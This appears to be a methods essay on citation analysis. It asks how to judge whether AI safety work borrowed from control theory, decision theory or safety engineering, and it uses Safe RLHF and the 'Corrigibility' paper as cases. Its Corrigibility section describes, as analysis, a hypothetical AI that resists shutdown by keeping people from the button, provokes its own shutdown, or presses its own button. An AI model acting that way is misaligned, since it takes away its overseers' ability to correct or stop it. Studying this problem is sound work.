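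Authors rated the influence as very minor or minor (1 or 2) in 54% of cases. Minor influence typically meant an added sentence or two in the discussion. They discovered about 58% of their references before the project began or early in the work, and the rest later, when they had presumably made many of the main decisions. They gave their lowest quality ratings to references they discovered during peer review.

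The 54% is probably a little high for an ordinary reference list. Teplitskiy and colleagues sampled cited papers evenly across levels of citation count, but real reference lists contain more of the highly cited papers, which had more influence. The second reference in each pair was more highly cited on average, which partly corrects for this. A reference with minor influence can also involve borrowing. An author who takes one useful lemma from a control theory paper has borrowed from it, but might truthfully say that it influenced only a small part of the research.

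The survey found that references to highly cited works were more likely to have had a major influence on the citing paper. Gilbert's account might suggest the opposite, since famous works are the most persuasive to cite. After adjusting for differences between authors and fields, the estimated chance that a reference had major or very major influence was 6.2% if the cited work had one citation, 15.6% if it had 1,000, and 20.6% if it had 10,000. Authors also tended to discover famous works earlier and read them more closely. Even so, by this estimate about four in five references to the most famous works had no major influence on the citing paper.

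Applying these figures to an older field's founding works is risky, because the main set of cited papers came from 2000, 2005 and 2010, so none was more than 15 years old when the citing authors used it. Perfunctory citation may well be more common for Maxwell or Wiener, whom people often mention for historical colour. Still, the survey shows that a large share of ordinary references had little influence on the citing authors, by their own account, which matters for anyone counting references to control theory or decision theory. So it would not be surprising if most AI safety papers that refer to AI ethics do not engage with it.

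### Influence without a reference

The survey asked only about works that authors had cited, so it could not detect uncited influences. Finding those requires studying a paper's content and working out what it used. MacRoberts and MacRoberts (2010), in *Problems of citation analysis*, did this for articles in biogeography, the study of where species live. They found that the articles did not cite most of the work that had influenced them. They also found that authors tended to cite some types of influential article and leave out others, and made extensive use of work that hardly anyone cited.

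AI safety researchers, like biogeographers, draw on several types of source, including journal articles, textbooks, engineering standards and forum posts, though they may cite them more carefully. If they cite the articles and omit the standards, a citation count will understate borrowing from safety engineering more than borrowing from decision theory.

Some references are missing because an idea has become so familiar that people no longer cite its source. Merton called this obliteration by incorporation. Physicists who write about general relativity, for instance, rarely cite Einstein's 1915 paper. The same could easily happen to feedback, expected utility or fault-tolerant design.

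Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, measured a closely related effect. They define a hidden citation as a clear mention of a discovery without a reference to the publication that introduced it. Their method has four main steps:

1. Collect the passages around references in about 708,000 physics papers, and pair each phrase in a passage with the work cited there.
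2. Use a statistical model to sort these pairs into topics.
3. Call a phrase a catchphrase if more than 95% of its occurrences belong to one topic, and call a paper foundational if it accounts for more than 5% of the topic's pairs.
4. Search for papers that use the catchphrase but cite none of the topic's foundational papers.

"Quantum discord", a term from quantum information theory, belonged to a single topic in 1,916 of its 1,919 occurrences, so it easily qualified. Writing about quantum discord without citing a foundational paper on it counts as a hidden citation.

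Meng and colleagues identified 343 such topics in physics. The foundational papers had on average 0.98 hidden citations for every ordinary one, so counting references would capture only about half the credit. The ratio varied widely, and the 1981 paper that introduced cosmological inflation had 8.8 hidden citations for every ordinary one. These ratios are provisional because the method works on topics, and dividing a topic's credit among individual papers involves some guesswork. They also apply only to very successful ideas, since the foundational papers averaged 434 ordinary citations, compared with 1.4 for all physics papers in the collection.

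Papers seem less likely to cite a source for a topic when the topic is familiar. The more often papers mentioned a topic, the less likely each mention was to come with a citation (a correlation of −0.61), while the number of citations the topic had already received made almost no difference. The chance that a paper mentioning a topic would also cite a foundational work dropped by about 20% over 20 years. The rate at which AI safety papers cite control theory could therefore fall even if they use it as much as before, or more.

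Much of the missing credit goes to other works. For three of the four topics that Meng and colleagues examined in detail, around 60% of papers with a hidden citation cited another work that cited a foundational paper, often a review or a book. For randomly chosen references, the figure was negligible. When they included these indirect citations, the chance that a paper credited the foundational work rose over time instead of falling. An AI safety paper might likewise cite the 2021 review of safe robot learning but none of the roughly 70 control theory works that the review cites. A path of two citations is a better clue to influence when it leads to a particular founding paper than when it leads to a large field.

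Hidden citations also directly affect control engineering, one of the older fields. One of the computer science topics was "Kalman", short for a method of refining an estimate as new measurements arrive, which is a standard tool in control engineering. A study that looked for references to Kalman's original papers would miss the computer scientists who name his method without citing those papers.

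The method can't find every uncited influence, because it needs a phrase that points to one body of work. "Lyapunov function" might qualify, but "feedback" is too general, as "quantum mechanics" was in physics. If a safety researcher described proportional feedback in plain words, as in the invented warehouse monitor example, the software would find nothing. For 78.8% of the foundational papers, the catchphrases do not appear in the paper's title or abstract, so a list of search terms taken from an older field's classic papers would often contain the wrong words. A hidden citation can also be as perfunctory as an ordinary one, since a paper can mention Kalman in passing.

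### Independent rediscovery

An AI safety paper can also resemble older work because its authors had the same idea independently. Merton (1963) called such cases multiples and wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that the history of science contains thousands of them, some nearly simultaneous and others years apart. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had published a list of about 150 in 1922. Several people also noticed independently that multiples reveal something about how science works, and Merton's partial list of them includes Macaulay, Engels and Einstein.

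Many of the physicist Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again, according to *Classics in Historiography of Science*. They could not have borrowed his results, because nobody had seen them. It is much harder to establish that AI safety researchers reached a result independently, because the older literature is available in libraries and online.

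Merton's explanation was that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on the problem. He went further in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), proposing that all discoveries are in principle multiples and that those made only once are the ones that need explaining. This stronger claim is hard to test because, when only one person is known to have made a discovery, a supporter can always say that somebody else would have made it later.

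Even if only the weaker claim holds, rediscovery is a serious possibility in AI safety. Its researchers face some of the same problems as control engineers and use much of the same mathematics, and they may have little chance of hearing about the older work. Scientific American's *What's wrong with citation analysis* describes a researcher who cites her professors, her co-authors, people she has heard at conferences and the big names in her field, and is bound to miss some relevant material. If none of those people are control engineers, she could reinvent a control method without realizing it.

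Asking authors whether they worked independently is useful but not decisive. Merton observed that few scientists stay calm on learning that their best work is a rediscovery, so authors have a motive to play down a predecessor. They may also not know where an idea came from. Anyone who has used a thermostat has seen feedback at work, and a researcher who later builds a monitor on that principle could sincerely call it original. In such cases, rediscovery is hard to distinguish from borrowing through intermediaries.

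### What a missing citation is worth

Uncited influence and rediscovery can both produce resemblance without citation, so such resemblance can favour one explanation over the other only if people who borrow usually cite. Suppose 200 AI safety papers contain a method that closely resembles one from control theory, and that 100 of them borrowed it and 100 rediscovered it. A reader who doesn't know which papers borrowed the method could treat a missing citation as evidence of rediscovery only if most of the 100 that borrowed it cited their source.

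Suppose 100 papers borrowed a method from control theory and another 100 rediscovered it. Half the borrowers cite control theory, and so do 10 of the rediscoverers, perhaps because a reviewer mentioned it. Of the 140 papers that don't cite it, 50 (36%) borrowed the method, so a missing citation lowers the probability of borrowing only from 50% to 36%. If 90 of the borrowers had cited control theory, the probability would have fallen to 10%.

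In this example, a citation is stronger evidence of borrowing. If half the borrowers cite control theory, 60 papers cite it in total, and 50 of those (83%) borrowed the method. The share is this high because rediscoverers seldom add citations afterwards, and it would be lower in a field whose reviewers insist on them. Determining whether a particular paper borrowed or rediscovered the method requires other evidence, such as shared notation or earlier drafts.

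### When errors average out

Defenders of citation analysis can accept all this and reply that nobody should judge a field by single references. Some authors cite too much and others too little, but these errors may largely cancel out over thousands of papers, and a large difference between two groups probably reflects more than these errors.

*Citation Indexes for Retrieval and Research Evaluation*, a conference talk, offers some support for this by citing a large National Academy of Sciences study of American doctoral programmes. The study compared ratings of each programme's faculty with several measures of their output, and citations had the clearest relationship with the ratings. Faculty in the highest-rated programmes received many more citations.

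That is decent evidence that citations track reputation, but it doesn't show that they track intellectual descent. The two measures also aren't entirely independent. Teplitskiy and colleagues showed a random 15% of respondents how often others had cited each work. Seeing the counts lowered respondents' quality ratings for works in the bottom half by citations, but made no substantial difference for the top half. Citation counts may influence people who rate departments in the same way.

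The averaging argument works best when the groups have similar citing habits. The share of papers that cite an older field is

share that cite = b × s + (1 − b) × f

where b is the share of papers that borrow from the field, s is the chance that a borrower cites it, and f is the chance that any other paper cites it. The table applies this to invented groups of 1,000 papers or posts each.

| Group | Borrow (b) | Borrowers who cite (s) | Others who cite (f) | Total that cite |
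|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal papers on topic A | 400 | 50% | 10% | 260 |
| Journal papers on topic B | 200 | 50% | 10% | 180 |
| Forum posts | 400 | 30% | 1% | 126 |
| Journal papers | 200 | 80% | 5% | 200 |

In the first pair, both groups have the same citation habits, so the group that borrows more also cites more. Citations still understate the gap, which is 20 percentage points for borrowing and 8 for citation. In the second pair, the forum posts borrow twice as often, but the journal papers cite the older field more. Collecting more papers wouldn't correct this reversed order. It might look like a fluke with 100 papers per group, but it would look like a firm result with 10,000.

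Forum writers and journal authors very likely have different citation habits, partly because no referee asks forum writers to add references before they post. Citation habits can vary even within one science. Murugesan and Moravcsik (1978), in *Variation of the nature of citation measures with journals and scientific specialties*, studied theoretical physics articles and found differences by specialty and region, including far fewer references per article in Soviet work.

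Comparisons within the journal literature are more reliable. In the survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues, the mix of minor and major influence varied only slightly across 15 fields, including electrical engineering, economics, and the history and philosophy of science. So a journal reference to control theory may, on average, indicate about as much influence as one to decision theory. But the survey covered only papers in a single journal database, and its selected fields did not include computer science. Similar shares of minor references across fields also do not show that authors in those fields omit their sources equally often.

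Missing citations could also distort a comparison between the older fields. Some of control theory's tools have been familiar for decades and are named after people such as Kalman or Lyapunov, which makes them easy to mention without a reference. Safety cases are new to most AI researchers, so a paper that uses one has to explain it and has more reason to cite a source. If AI safety papers gave 1% of their references to control theory and 1% to safety engineering, control theory could well be the larger influence.

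## Testing a claim of continuity or novelty

Citation counts can make the group of papers that borrowed less look like the one that borrowed more, so a claim that one work borrowed from another has to rest on evidence from the papers themselves. Testing such a claim takes six steps, each with a useful tool that has a typical way of failing.

| Step | Tool | How the tool can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim narrowly | One sentence naming the idea, the older work and the newer paper | If the idea is too general, something older always matches |
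| 2. Fix the order of dates | First editions and earliest public drafts | Reference lists often give the date of a reprint |
| 3. Find the earliest match in the older field | Text-similarity software, which ranks documents by how alike they are | It can miss the same idea in different words |
| 4. Look for a route of transmission | Main path analysis, which finds the most travelled chains of citations, and authors' earlier careers | Some links in a chain are mere courtesies, and a career shows only that someone could have known the idea |
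| 5. Read the citing passage | Software that classifies what a citation is for | The purpose may be clear only from another part of the paper |
| 6. Consider rival explanations | Acknowledgements and interviews | People forget, or play down a predecessor |

The wording of the claim limits what the other steps can show. "AI safety builds on control theory" is almost impossible to refute, because at least one AI safety paper will always fit. A more specific claim, such as "This training method uses the constraint set out in that 1999 book", could easily be false, and it identifies the two works to check.

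### How much a citation changes the odds

Suppose, using invented figures, that a reader starts with a 50% chance that a paper borrowed a method from an older field, and that 60% of papers that borrow the method cite its source. How strongly a citation suggests borrowing then depends on what share of the papers that didn't borrow the method cite that source anyway.

| Non-borrowers who cite the source | Chance of borrowing if the paper cites it | Chance of borrowing if it doesn't |
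|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 31% |
| 40% | 60% | 40% |

The values in the first row are 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1) = 0.86 and 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9) = 0.31. In the second row, a citation is barely informative.

The same calculation works from any starting probability when expressed as odds. In the first row, a citation multiplies the odds of borrowing by 0.6/0.1 = 6, and a missing citation multiplies them by 0.4/0.9, or 4/9. If shared notation had already raised the odds to 3 to 1 (75%), a missing citation would lower them to 4 to 3 (57%), so borrowing would still be more likely than not. But a second citation to the same source shouldn't multiply the odds by 6 again, since one decision by the authors probably produced both.

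### What a citation is for

The passage around a citation often shows whether the paper makes any use of the cited work. Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field*, trained software to judge this for papers on language processing. Their scheme has seven functions. Two of them matter most for borrowing: "uses", where a paper takes data or a method from the cited work, and "extends", where it develops that data or method further. Of the 1,969 citations that their annotators labelled, 1,021 gave background, 365 were uses and 22 were extensions. (The team added extra examples of some rare functions, so these proportions are rough.)

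The annotators also recorded whether each citation was essential for understanding the paper's contribution or only placed the paper in context. The software found 56% of the essential citations, and 68% of the citations it labeled essential were correct. Given 100 essential citations, it would find 56 and mislabel about 26 others as essential, for a total of about 82. That total might be good enough for a rough count across a field, but the individual labels are too unreliable for testing a claim about one paper.

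One of its main difficulties was that the correct label can depend on information outside the citing sentence. In an example from Jurgens and colleagues, the correct label for a citation of ImageNet is "uses", because the previous sentence says that the paper's own dataset links words to ImageNet. The citing sentence describes ImageNet as a widely used image database, so on its own it looks like background.

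Language models now do much of this work. *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (2025) tests general-purpose open models, using either examples in the prompt or a small amount of extra training to teach them the task. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) uses a model to label each citation as supporting, contrasting or mentioning, based on the citing sentence, the sentences around it, the section heading and the paper's title. Cohen's kappa between the model's labels and the majority label of three human annotators was 0.60.

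The 2026 scheme wouldn't help much with a continuity claim. "Supporting" covers both a cited method that the paper adopts and a cited finding that agrees with it, and only the first is borrowing. The model is also given no information about the cited work, so it can't be used to check whether the method appears there. It is also hard to tell how much the software has improved since 2016. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019), a review of earlier research on citation, found that results in this area weren't comparable because the studies used different categories, methods and data. The software is best for finding promising passages, which a person then needs to read.

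### A continuity claim: constraints in chatbot training

A Markov decision process is a model of repeated choice. Each action earns a reward and affects what situation the agent faces next. In a constrained Markov decision process, actions also have costs. The agent looks for the policy π (its rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total reward J(π), subject to

J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_C(π) is the expected total cost and d is the limit. Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) sets out the theory. It belongs to operations research as much as to control theory, so even a successful test would support only a narrow claim about this model.

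The dates and topics fit a natural account of how the idea reached AI safety, but one of the links is missing from the papers' references. In this account, Altman supplied the theory, *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO, 2017) adapted it to neural networks, and *Safe RLHF* (2023) applied the result to chatbots.

#### From Altman to CPO

The first link holds, since *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) cites Altman for the constrained framework, states its problem in that form, and refers readers to his book for the theory. It also cites "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" on the dangers of letting a robot explore freely. The paper contributes a new algorithm that updates a neural network in small steps, each designed to keep the expected cost close to or below the limit. In one test, simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay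 inside a narrower safe area.

In their acknowledgements, Achiam and colleagues thank Peter Chen, who "independently and concurrently" derived an equivalent version of one of their mathematical results. The references couldn't have shown this, and without the note, anyone who later came across Chen's version might have assumed that one had copied the other.

#### The missing link from CPO to Safe RLHF

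Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chatbot on people's comparisons of its answers. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked people to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. The chatbot then learned to maximise the expected reward while keeping the expected cost below a limit.

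Training maximises reward − λ × cost, where λ is a penalty that rises when the average cost is too high and falls when it is low enough. Suppose answer A has a reward of 5 and a cost of 2, and answer B has a reward of 3 and a cost of −1. With λ at 0.5, A scores 4 and B scores 3.5. With λ at 1, A scores 3 and B scores 4, so training favours the safer answer.

Safe RLHF, by Dai and colleagues, cites Altman for the constrained framework and Yinlam Chow and colleagues for an earlier outline of the scheme it uses as its objective. It doesn't cite CPO. Its mathematics is also closer to Chow's method, which adjusts the penalty gradually during training. Achiam and colleagues contrast that method with CPO, which was meant to improve on it by recalculating the penalty at every update. CPO and Safe RLHF both cite Altman and Chow, so their references suggest that they share sources, not that Safe RLHF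 derives from CPO.

CPO could still have influenced Safe RLHF without a citation. Both papers find that an adjustable penalty works better than several fixed ones, but this is weak evidence of influence because the comparison is an obvious experiment for anyone who proposes an adjustable penalty. A better check would be whether Dai's team had used CPO in earlier work.

Dai and colleagues credit the penalty method in Safe RLHF to a work on nonlinear programming, a branch of optimisation, rather than to control theory. A control engineer might still claim the method for control theory, because its rule measures how far the cost is from its limit and adjusts the penalty accordingly, which is a form of feedback.

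This case also shows how software could misclassify a citation. In the sentence citing Altman, the paper states only that researchers generally formulate safe reinforcement learning as a constrained Markov decision process. That sentence alone looks like background, but the paper's training objective is a constrained problem of this kind.

#### One book with three dates

Dai and colleagues date Altman's book to 2021, the year of a later edition. In an automated analysis, this date would place the book four years after CPO, too late to have influenced it. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) instead cites a 1995 technical report by Altman with the same title. CPO gives the right year for the book, but its entry includes an ISSN, which is used for journals, and a digital identifier that seems to belong to a 1996 article. Automatic matching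 could easily list these citations of Altman's theory under several unrelated works.

The paper by Chow and colleagues has the same problem. CPO cites it as 2015, Safe RLHF as 2017, and a paper that builds on Safe RLHF as 2018.

#### What the later papers credit

That later paper is *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026). They take their two-stage procedure for collecting human judgements from Dai and colleagues, and prove that their own training algorithms converge on the best policy under certain assumptions. They cite Altman and CPO only in an appendix, and the main text defines a constrained Markov decision process without a citation.

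The appendix lists CPO among algorithms "based on primal-dual methods", although "Constrained Policy Optimization" had distinguished it from that group. A search for "Achiam" would also produce a false match in the first sentence of the introduction, which cites the GPT-4 technical report. Josh Achiam is the report's first author, but the report isn't about constrained policies.

Liu and colleagues say they built both algorithms on earlier ones by Dongsheng Ding and colleagues, one of which appeared at the American Control Conference. One of Ding's co-authors was Tamer Başar, whose book on H-infinity control is in the reference list of "Concrete Problems". This is a plausible route from control theory that bypasses both CPO and Safe RLHF. Başar's career alone wouldn't establish it, but the statement by Liu and colleagues establishes the last step, from Ding's algorithms to theirs.

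Main path analysis would struggle with this case. The method arranges works by date, finds every route through the citations from the oldest works to the newest, and gives each link a weight equal to the number of routes that use it. The main path is the chain with the heaviest links. With only Altman's book, CPO, Safe RLHF and the paper by Liu and colleagues, there are three routes:

- Altman → Liu and colleagues
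- Altman → CPO → Liu and colleagues
- Altman → Safe RLHF → Liu and colleagues

Each link is on exactly one route and so has a weight of 1, which means the chain through CPO ties with the chain through Safe RLHF. Yet Liu and colleagues used a procedure from Safe RLHF but only listed CPO among earlier algorithms. A larger network might break the tie, but the method would still treat the two citations as equal. It would also miss Ding's contribution unless someone had included his papers.

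Other recent papers differ in whether they credit the original source or an intermediary. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) cites Altman's book directly, with the 1999 date, when it defines the model. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) credits the constrained treatment of chatbot training to Dai and colleagues. It aims for every policy tried during training to satisfy the safety limits, which is very close to CPO's aim and worth following up. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also attributes the constrained problem to Safe RLHF, and lists three follow-ups that change the constraint or the method of training under it.

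Even a citation to the original work may have come from a later paper. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) cites Altman (2021) and Chow (2017) for the constrained problem and Bertsekas (1997) for the penalty method. The earlier *Safe RLHF* cites the same three works, with the same dates, for the same purposes. Its Bertsekas entry points to a single journal page, probably a review of his textbook. The later team may have copied these references from *Safe RLHF* without opening the works, although both teams could have used the same online citation tool.

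The clearest evidence of descent comes from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which says of Safe RLHF that "our work builds on this approach". The mathematics supports this claim, since the method keeps Safe RLHF's separate reward and cost models but requires the trained chatbot to meet the safety limit with high probability.

These checks support the claim that Safe RLHF uses a constrained Markov decision process and credits Altman and Chow for it. The references don't show that Safe RLHF descends from CPO, though that account sounds more familiar.

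### A novelty claim: "Corrigibility"

MIRI released *Corrigibility* on 18 October 2014, and the paper appeared at a workshop in January 2015. MIRI's announcement described it as "a new problem area in Friendly AI research" (Friendly AI was MIRI's name for work on making advanced AI beneficial). In the abstract, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) write, "We introduce the notion of corrigibility".

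An AI system is corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though a rational agent would normally have reasons to resist. Soares and colleagues study the simplest kind of correction, a shutdown button. They want a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes for the agent) that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the button from being pressed.
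3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to.
4. Any new agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

These conditions are hard to meet together. Suppose normal work is worth 10 to the agent and an obedient shutdown is worth 2. The agent then gains by keeping people away from the shutdown button. If shutdown is instead worth 15, the agent gains by provoking people to press the button, perhaps by behaving alarmingly.

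One proposed solution, utility indifference, adds a correction that makes the outcome equally valuable to the agent whether or not its shutdown button is pressed. But the agent then has no reason to give up even a little value to make sure that the machines it builds will shut down too. It can also gain by pressing its own button. In the paper's example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, and the correction makes the pressed case worth as much as the unpressed one, so the agent expects 10. Soares and colleagues conclude that none of the proposals they examined meets all the conditions.

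#### What exactly is supposed to be new?

At least three claims could hide behind the word "new":

- Nobody had worried about machines that people couldn't stop.
- Nobody had noticed that a goal-directed agent might resist being shut down.
- Nobody had named this problem and stated conditions for solving it.

The paper's references rule out the second claim. Soares and colleagues cite Stephen Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) for the point that agents have incentives to prevent their own shutdown. They credit utility indifference to a forthcoming paper by Stuart Armstrong, one of Soares's co-authors. Armstrong had already described the idea in 2010, so the date in the reference list makes it look newer than it is, as with Altman's book.

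The first claim is much broader than anything Soares and colleagues say, and Norbert Wiener's "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" (1960) refutes it. Wiener warned that a machine might act too fast for people to intervene before it had finished, and concluded that people had better be sure the purpose they gave it was the one they really wanted. Engineers were also building emergency stops long before 2014.

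The third claim needs a closer comparison. The table uses Wiener's warning, not everything he wrote, and common engineering practice.

| Condition in "Corrigibility" | Wiener's warning | Emergency shutdown engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Shuts down on command | People may be too slow to intervene | The main purpose of an emergency stop |
| No incentive to prevent the command | Absent | Partial match: workers sometimes bypass safety devices that slow them down |
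| No incentive to cause the command | Absent | Partial match: engineers try to prevent needless shutdowns, but the machine doesn't seek them |
| New agents also obey | Absent | Partial match: one stop often has to halt several connected machines |
| Otherwise pursues its normal goal | Not a stated condition | Normal operation continues until someone uses the stop |

The first condition has an obvious predecessor, and engineers face versions of several others. Wiener's machine is too fast to stop, and in a factory the workers have reasons to disable a stop control. In "Corrigibility", by contrast, the machine's own goals give it reasons to disable the control, and the problem is to choose goals that don't.

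So neither Wiener's warning nor ordinary emergency-stop engineering contains the five conditions, and the narrow novelty claim holds for this comparison. A wider search might still refute it. Economists, for example, have long studied how an employer can give a worker with different interests a reason to cooperate. Text-similarity software would not be enough for such a search, because it may not connect "shutdown button" and "utility function" with an engineer's "interlock" and "trip" or an economist's "principal" and "agent".

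#### Where the ideas came from

The paper has eight references. Five are to work on AI risk, by Armstrong, Bostrom (two), Omohundro and Yudkowsky. Two are to work on decision theory, a book by von Neumann and Morgenstern and an article by David Lewis. The last is about a circuit that an evolutionary algorithm designed. None are to Wiener, control theory or safety engineering.

Soares and colleagues clearly draw on decision theory. They model the agent as maximising expected utility and cite von Neumann and Morgenstern for the definition. They also relate the agent that presses its own button to Lewis's criticism that evidential decision theory encourages people to manage the news instead of changing the facts. A paper can therefore have a good claim to novelty and still depend on an older field.

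Wiener's absence from the reference list is only weak evidence that the idea didn't come from him. The list is so short that even people who had borrowed from him might well have left him out. If 80% of borrowers and 98% of non-borrowers would have omitted him, the missing reference would lower a 50% chance of borrowing only to 45%. These figures are also invented, but the effect would be small for any similar pair. Wiener's warning could have reached Soares and colleagues indirectly, perhaps through one of the works on AI risk that they cite. Checking those works for mentions of him would be quick, but finding one would show only a possible route.

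The paper's results could also plausibly have arisen without influence from Wiener or engineers. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* argues that they are straightforward consequences of expected utility maximisation. If so, anyone who combined decision theory with Omohundro's point about shutdown could have reached them. Finding out what the authors had read would require asking them or checking their notes or early drafts.

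### The wording each grade of evidence permits

The same evidence can sound stronger or weaker depending on the verb. These four wordings match what a reader can reasonably establish.

| Wording | Evidence needed | Example from the two cases |
|---|---|---|
| A resembles B | A specific feature that both share | The first condition in "Corrigibility" resembles the requirement for an emergency stop |
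| A cites B | A reference that really leads to B | Liu and colleagues cite CPO |
| A uses B | A passage, equation or experiment in which B's idea does some work | Safe RLHF uses a constrained Markov decision process |
| A derives from B | Use, the right order of dates, a documented route, and no rival explanation that fits as well | The 2025 paper on high-confidence constraints derives from Safe RLHF |

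A paper can use an idea without citing its source. A claim that a paper "derives from" earlier work also needs to specify which part does. It's fair to say that the algorithms of Liu and colleagues derive from Ding's, but not that the whole paper does, because its procedure for collecting human judgements came from Dai and colleagues. The adoption of safety cases also meets the standard for "derives from".

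Just as "resembles" is a cautious claim of continuity, "no earlier statement found in the sources searched", followed by a list of those sources, is a cautious claim of novelty. Calling something "first" requires a much wider search and a narrow description of what is new. Dai and colleagues sensibly claim that, to the best of their knowledge, Safe RLHF is the first integration of safe reinforcement learning with RLHF. One earlier example of the combination would refute this claim, but evidence that both parts are older would not.
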